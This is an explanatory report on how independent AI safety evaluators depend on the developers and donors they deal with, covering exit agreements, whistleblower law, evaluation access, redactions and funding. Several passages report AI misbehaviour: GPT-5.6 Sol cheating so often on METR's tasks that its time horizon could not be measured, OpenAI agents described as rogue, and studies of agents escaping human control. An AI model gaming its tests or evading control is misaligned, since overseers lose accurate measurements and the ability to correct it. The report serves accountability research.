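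That week Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they had led the team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. On May 17, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. Its lifelong non-disparagement clause forbade signatories to criticise the company, even with true or public information. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

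The secrecy clause mattered as much as the ban on criticism. Readers who know that a former employee signed such an agreement can discount that person's praise or silence. Otherwise, the person looks like an informed, independent witness with no complaints.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally more capable than people), had refused to sign. He publicly confirmed that he gave up what would probably have been a huge sum by refusing. After the article appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

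Both accounts can be true, because Kokotajlo could have left expecting to lose the money even if OpenAI had not yet cancelled anything. If employees believe a threat of this kind, it may silence most of them even if the company never carries it out.

On May 18 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

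Four days later Vox published leaked company documents that made this harder to believe. A termination letter signed by Kwon told the departing employee to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep any vested units. The founding documents of the company that held employees' equity contained several relevant powers:

- Vested equity would vanish if a former employee did not sign a general release within 60 days.
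- OpenAI could reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".
- It had full discretion over who could take part in tender offers.

Altman signed these papers in April 2023. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know about the terms. That is a reasonable inference, but the documents prove only that the powers existed and that Altman signed the papers. Executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause, and nothing in the leak shows whether Altman had read these.

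The documents also showed how the company had pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases the termination papers expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives warned them that not signing could affect their equity. Most signed. One hired a lawyer instead and was warned that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. Shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can never sell them. Altman's assurance about vested equity didn't cover this threat, because OpenAI could have carried it out without cancelling any shares.

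On May 23, OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. In a memo covered by a CNBC report that NBC Los Angeles carried, the company promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the non-solicitation clauses, which typically stop people from recruiting former colleagues. OpenAI would also remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. The release excluded agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described it as covering "a majority" of past employees.

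### Who stayed silent?

The terms and the release are well documented. How much criticism the terms actually prevented is mostly a matter of inference.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argues that OpenAI had kept hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it, and that the emails releasing them from this restriction had probably not gone to everyone, since so few people had publicly confirmed receiving one. The title refers to a "warrant canary", a standing public notice that a company has received no secret government demand. If the company removes the notice, readers can guess that such a demand has arrived. Similarly, former employees could state publicly that they were free of any non-disparagement agreement, and silence from others might suggest that they were still bound.

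The lack of confirmations is only weak evidence that people were still bound. Most former employees of any company never comment on it publicly, and someone who has just received an email from a lawyer may not want to announce it. The journalist who broke the story was quite confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is more convincing about the uncertainty, because when an agreement forbids people to mention it, outsiders can't tell whether a silent person is bound or has nothing to add.

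It is even harder to explain a particular person's silence. Sutskever's farewell message expressed confidence in OpenAI, which readers who knew about the agreements could easily take as a sign of holding something back, but which might equally have reflected an honest opinion, loyalty or a wish for privacy. Leike, who left the same month, at first wrote only "I resigned", but within days, before OpenAI released former employees from the agreements, wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

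Showing that an exit agreement distorted someone's testimony would require evidence that the person signed it, knew something damaging, and then left it out of a public statement about the company. Nobody has produced such evidence for more than a few people, if any. But the agreements could have prevented a great deal of criticism without leaving this kind of evidence, so its absence offers little reassurance.

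### Anthropic's agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, alleged that Anthropic had used similar agreements. Citing private information, he said he was confident that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the promise. He was not aware of Anthropic withholding vested equity as OpenAI had threatened to do, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

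Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in July that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, then confirmed having signed an agreement that explicitly forbade discussing its existence. Anthropic had since released Nanda from it.

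The main allegation was therefore correct, but the difference in method still matters. A severance agreement offers someone new money in exchange for silence, and a person who refuses is no worse off. OpenAI threatened people with the loss of something they had already earned, which is harder to resist. For the public, though, a secret promise has much the same effect however the company obtained it.

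In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment on employee agreements to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement terms on candidates, employees or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promises that any non-disparagement clause in an agreement will not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

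This covers the essentials for a counter-expert. A former Anthropic employee can dispute a capability rating in public, and readers can ask whether the person has signed anything. But some criticism doesn't obviously count as a safety concern, such as a complaint that the company exaggerated a model's abilities to sell it. The company can also rewrite the policy that contains the promise, so a former employee with a lot to lose would be wise to get a release in writing.

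### The "Right to Warn" letter and whistleblower law

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's release memo, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted the New York Times' summary of the group's complaints that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first and had used hardball tactics to keep workers from voicing concerns.

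The signatories argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough. Those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal because no one had regulated it. They asked companies for four commitments:

- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
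- They would let current and former staff raise such concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The second request is the most useful for opposing experts. An employee who doubts a rating often knows which test the developer ran badly or left out, while an outside expert may have the freedom and time to build a case against it. An independent organisation that could lawfully receive the information would connect the two.

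California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting concerns, or to retaliate against them for doing so. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported.

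SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so during the July dispute over GPT-5.6, an OpenAI employee who believed the company had knowingly misapplied its definition of "Critical" could have had grounds to report it. The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't protect an employee who gives the same evidence to outside critics such as Calvin or Johnston.

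It also protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This part of the act doesn't cover contractors, outside evaluators, or engineers on other teams who come across a bad result. Other whistleblower laws may protect some of them, but usually only if they report a breach of law.

European law is broader in this respect. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, shareholders and former workers as well as employees. It protects people who go public if they first reported the matter and the authorities did not act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. It also shields them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed they had to break it to reveal the breach. It is unclear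 how much the directive would help someone who did the work in San Francisco.

Neither law treats a disagreement about capabilities as a protected disclosure. Someone who merely thinks that a token budget was too small, or that nine unsolved challenges prove little, has a professional objection but no evidence of a breach. Counter-experts mostly raise objections of this kind, so the wording of their exit agreements matters more to them than whistleblower law.

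### What former employees still owe and own

In 2024, OpenAI released most former staff from a ban on criticizing the company, but not from their duty to keep its secrets. A former employee may now argue that a rating is wrong, but generally can't publish an internal test result to prove it. For example, a former OpenAI researcher who had seen a VulnLMP curve of the kind missing from the GPT-5.6 card could urge the company to publish it, but could not give it to a critic without legal risk.

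Confidentiality also makes some objections less persuasive. If a former insider calls a test inadequate but cannot give the details, readers have to decide how far to trust that person. The developer can reply with whatever internal results it chooses to release. An adjudicator with access to confidential material could hear both sides in private, which would help former employees more than anyone else.

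The release also let former staff keep their shares, as it had to if nobody was to lose earned pay for speaking. Critics therefore still had a financial reason to go easy on the company, and they still needed OpenAI's cooperation to sell. Asked about access to tender offers in May 2024, a spokesperson made no commitment but said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

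Once a company goes public, former employees can resolve the conflict created by their shares by selling them after a few months, but their personal ties to colleagues last longer. A researcher who spent years on a team may be asked to judge tests that close friends designed, and those friends could lose a bonus, a product launch or their reputation if the findings are damaging. The researcher may also want to work with them again.

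## Evaluators' dependence on the companies they test

An evaluation organisation can bar staff from a project if they own shares in the developer or have close friends there, and still depend on that developer. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, and it sets the terms, including which version the evaluator gets, how much computing power the evaluator can use, and who may edit the report.

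### Invitation and access

Most evaluations start with an invitation from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's model evaluations since 2023 and labels each one either a partnership or a test with no company involvement. Of the 15 entries, 12 are partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, Chinese models that anyone could download. An evaluator can test a public model without an invitation, but only after the developer has decided to release it.

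Developers have published reasonable criteria for choosing evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in assessing frontier models and independence, which rules out holding Anthropic equity or depending on the company financially or operationally. In October 2026, Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. But Anthropic decides who meets the criteria. If several evaluators qualify, it can pick the one whose methods or past reports it likes best, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had done so.

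The developer also decides what the evaluator gets to test. METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI gave the team several early versions, but not the final one, which was better at some of the relevant skills. The team couldn't fine-tune the model either. METR later wrote that no one should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which it had also tested. It called these tests informal pilots or research collaborations. It had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the models' release.

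Access had improved greatly by June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR still relied on OpenAI's figures for part of its conclusion. It tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

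METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, and it concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but an outside evaluation is a weaker check on a developer when it relies on the developer's own scores.

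OpenAI also influences how evaluators run its models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company gives evaluators specific guidance on drawing out a model's full ability. It asks those testing capabilities to do at least one baseline run through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This probably improves the tests, and evaluators remain free to try stronger scaffolds. But they can't easily tell whether the guidance left out something that OpenAI's staff know.

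Evaluators also have limited time, because the developer sets the release date. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, and the model came out on August 7. OpenAI therefore had less than a week to act on any late finding without postponing the launch.

### Free tokens or a fee

Scores depend on the token budget, so a developer that gives an evaluator free computing credits can unintentionally affect the result. OpenAI's playbook cites a cyberattack simulation in which performance improved by up to 59% when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

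METR says it has never taken funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Donations provide most of its funding, and it can't accept any made or directed by employees of frontier developers. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and set standards for evidence about AI risk, and helps keep its research accurate.

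Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo considers this the right arrangement until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms to be promising. It refuses outcome-dependent fees, work that would misrepresent its research, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company being tested.

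The rule against grants makes sense even for an organisation that charges fees, because a fee pays for specified work, while a company can give, increase or cut off a grant for almost any reason.

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash, credits or both, and that some decline it. It also says that payment never depends on the results.

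That promise covers the current contract, but an evaluator may also be thinking about the next one. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 per evaluation and hopes for six more from the same developer. If a harsh report lowered the chance of each by 20 percentage points, the firm would lose an expected 6 × $200,000 × 0.2 = $240,000. This is more than the fee for the report, even though no payment depended on a result.

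Under its policy, METR has no fee to lose, but if a developer stopped working with it, METR would still lose early access to models and probably the free tokens too. Losing the tokens would also hurt its other research, which uses them. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much METR depends on developers without knowing what the tokens are worth.

METR's model seems safer for a tester than Apollo's, because METR could keep paying its staff after a break with any one developer. Apollo's model, however, can grow with demand and doesn't need donors, who may have interests of their own. Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator and pay the fee would be safer still.

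### Confidentiality and review of the draft

Before an evaluator sees anything confidential, it signs a non-disclosure agreement. For example, one contract excerpt that OpenAI published in November 2025 allows the evaluator to publish research based on its work if the publication is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement.

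Under another, less restrictive excerpt, most confidentiality duties end two years after disclosure, although trade secrets stay protected, and researchers can publish non-commercial results from the public version of a model without approval. But the most useful results for a capability rating often come from a version without safeguards, which the public never gets. The evaluator would still need approval to publish those results while they were still relevant.

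Secret contract terms create the same problem for readers as OpenAI's old exit agreements did. OpenAI has partly solved it for its own testers by publishing the contract excerpts, but these are only illustrative, and the terms may differ between evaluators.

Evaluators have good reasons to be discreet. A leak could help attackers or a rival company, and no developer would share much with an organisation that leaked. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. As a result, outsiders may not know that an evaluation is happening, and wouldn't notice if it ended early.

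The developer then reviews the draft. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check could cover a lot, since an evaluator and a developer may disagree about what is accurate. When METR tested Sol, its informal understanding was that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text but would look only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

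METR's Lucas Sato listed what one such review removed from METR's GPT-5 report, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and some context about the interim report. Sato said none of the cuts affected the conclusions or tone. They still made those conclusions harder to contest, because a counter-expert would want to read the longer extracts.

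### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside those companies could escape human control. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was published in May.

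The main gain was that no company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the participants a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR also designed the process to repeat periodically instead of following product releases, which should reduce the pressure of launch dates.

METR conceded a good deal in return, and disclosed the concessions in the report:

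- A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment.
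- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR said that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

Letting companies withdraw without public disclosure seems the most serious concession. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked its private report, readers would see the same four names. The option also gave each company leverage while METR was drafting the private reports, because METR would lose the company's evidence if it left. There is no sign that any company used the option or threatened to, but under the terms, readers would not have been told.

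METR says the claims it omitted were both hard to defend and marginal, and most careful authors would cut such claims. But METR had a reason to apply this standard more strictly to criticism than to praise, and readers can't check whether it did. A counter-expert might also have wanted to raise some of the claims METR dropped.

Most of these concessions probably did not change METR's central conclusions. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to those conclusions, and its overall finding was not flattering to the companies. The redactions and omissions more likely left outsiders with less information for forming their own view.

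The terms improved again in the autumn. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The terms also let METR describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

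Even when evaluators have the right to criticise redactions, readers still can't see the redacted evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

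For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. The two sides may have agreed on these terms before then, since the work began in August. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

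Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A second expert would be most useful in such a case, but could not see the redacted evidence.

### The next invitation

A reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on this point, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that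 some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

The record so far gives some reason to think that a developer will tolerate criticism. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that Anthropic's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. According to METR's *Updates* page, METR went on to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and to review two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. Anthropic also gave METR its deepest access yet after the critical review.

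That example involves only one evaluator and one developer, and METR is probably the hardest evaluator to drop. It is well known, so a developer that cut it off would have to answer questions from the press. A smaller firm might not hear from the developer again, and its non-disclosure agreement could prevent it from explaining why. The lack of public cases in which a developer punished an evaluator is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

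Developers may also be starting to need evaluators more. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Both measures make it harder for a developer to have no outside evaluator, but they help a particular evaluator only if the developer can't easily replace it with a more lenient one.

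The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard can't deal with the influence of future access. Its checklist covers jobs that evaluation staff hold with the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs or pending offers. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about current jobs.

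METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. But disclosure seems inadequate here because the public could not see most of the key evidence and had to rely on the judgement of METR's team. Recusing someone who is negotiating for a job at the company would be a small burden for an organisation of METR's size.

### FrontierMath and Scale AI

A developer can also influence the people who write a test or own the testing firm. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the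 benchmark.

Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch held back a separate set to verify results.

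None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored around 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used much more computing power. The harm was that people read the December score as a result on an independent benchmark. If Epoch had been free to name its funder, they could have asked about training data and the hold-out set immediately.

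Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, had conflicts of interest before it was appointed as an evaluator, and they grew afterward. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing advanced models, chose Scale as its first approved outside evaluator. Scale was already selling data to companies whose models it might test, and Meta had taken part in one of its funding rounds in 2024. The tie to Meta was modest until four months after the appointment, when Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence.

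The deal gave Scale a reason to be lenient with Meta's models and Meta's rivals a reason to withhold their unreleased models from Scale. There is no public evidence that the stake biased any government test. The case still suggests that an institute should check an evaluator's ownership before each engagement and be able to end the appointment if the owner changes.

The same issue has come up on a smaller scale with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the shares, a rival owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar the arrangement on that basis.

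### Who designs a test and who can run it

FrontierMath was a good test, but its designers did not control everything it depended on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides power over an evaluation into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. It includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and the lesser power to contribute tasks or data under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

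Adan and colleagues describe four arrangements, which differ in how much control evaluators have over a test's design and the resources needed to run it. In "dependent innovation", evaluators design a test but can't run or sustain it without resources that others control. In "extractive collaboration", outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design, and the participants supply data, labour or some of the tasks. In a third arrangement, evaluators run tests that others designed. The best of the four is "constrained independence", in which evaluators control the design and at least part of the infrastructure but lack the resources to expand or continue.

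Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of national AI institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both also controlled their infrastructure. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Because there were so few projects, they treat the result as a documented pattern and make no statistical claim.

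The joint tests are more informative because most of the ten members come from rich countries. If poverty alone explained the pattern, most members would have run models as well as helping to design the tests. In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Some others ran tests too, including Australia's in both later exercises, but the published reports document no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of them.

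Kenya's role grew between exercises. In February 2025 its institute annotated and analysed model responses in Kiswahili. In July it built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and was one of only two members outside the leaders to contribute new tasks. The leaders ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own instruments. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili did not control the scoring. The reports don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles, and a division of labour among willing partners is not necessarily a problem. But the published arrangements gave Kenya's institute no clear way to rerun a test if it disagreed with the score.

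The framework also helps explain METR's position, although Adan and colleagues did not analyse it. METR designs its own tests and writes its own conclusions, but developers control the unreleased models it tests, the reasoning records and often the tokens. This is close to dependent innovation, even though METR is far richer than any of the African projects. More money would let METR hire staff and buy tokens for public models, but would not give it a right to test unreleased ones.

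Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator that relies on free credits from a provider to have only partial control over its infrastructure, because the provider can withdraw them. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts. By that measure, METR's funding is its most independent asset, at least until its donors decide whether to renew it.

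## Philanthropic funding of evaluators

Some of METR's donors also support other organisations that test frontier models or write the tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, linked every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own, and the remaining 166 or so came from others, roughly two per card.

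The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders had picked evaluators at random.

Funding can easily be more concentrated than chance would predict, though. Brundage and colleagues count only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, so anyone who wants to pay for this work will probably support several of them. Funders of research on a rare disease would also look concentrated by this measure. The result is good evidence that a few funders matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that they influenced any finding.

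The study also covers only evaluations that a developer chose to mention and funders that someone chose to name. It counts a short multiple-choice test and weeks of work on a new model as one evaluation each, so the 68% doesn't measure how much of the important evidence came from inside the companies.

### The main donors

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. Those totals cover all its causes, including global health and animal welfare.

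Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at about $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was some 20 times larger than philanthropy for AI safety as a whole. That implies AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024, only part of which went to evaluation.

Besides supporting evaluators, Coefficient paid for Cybench and LAB-Bench, which test cyberattack and biology skills. The British and American government institutes have used these tests on unreleased models, so a donor can influence what a system card reports without funding anyone named in it.

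Epoch AI, the institute behind the FrontierMath benchmark, depends heavily on Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which covers donations of $70,000 or more, lists $47.8 million from Coefficient since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient supplied roughly 96% of the total. That total excludes small gifts, a grant of unstated size from Schmidt Sciences, and Epoch's paid work for companies and governments. Coefficient says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source, and its share of Epoch's funding is far larger than that.

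Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may resist it, received $36,566,000 from Coefficient in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

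*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous essay, cites tax filings showing that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. A grant can cover several years, so low revenue in one year doesn't mean that a donor has lost interest. But an organisation with such uneven income has to care a lot about the opinions of potential large donors.

METR has a more varied list. METR got its first large-scale funding through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. It also thanks these donors, among others:

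- general foundations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy
- pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants
- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and technology founders such as Dylan Field
- the UK AI Security Institute

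METR doesn't name Coefficient among its donors, although *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. METR doesn't publish the size of each named donor's gift, so readers can't tell what share of its budget Pew and Packard supply. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the fund's giving at $150 million since 2019. Tallinn also gave $600,000 directly to Epoch.

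AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes audits, had raised $7.5 million when it launched. Kahn lists Coefficient, Fathom, Halcyon Futures and former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston among its backers. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI, is also a backer and has a commercial reason to want audits. AVERI also took donations from current and former staff of frontier developers, though not from executives. Miles Brundage called these donors "people who know where the bodies are buried" and said they wanted more accountability.

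### Donors with shares in developers

Several of these donors were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Anthropic's announcement of the round also named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors. Between them, these three fund Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. METR, Epoch, Redwood and AVERI have each received support from at least one of those organizations.

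Someone who invested in Anthropic in 2021 may have sold the shares or given them away by 2026. A donor who gives them to a foundation no longer profits personally, but a conflict of interest remains if the foundation keeps the shares, because its grant budget then rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

Coefficient has come close to describing such a budget. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), it said it was making a large gift to global health because it expected more money from Good Ventures and others, much of which depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". This seems to mean shares in AI developers, especially as Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of giving, but the statement doesn't name any company or establish who owns what.

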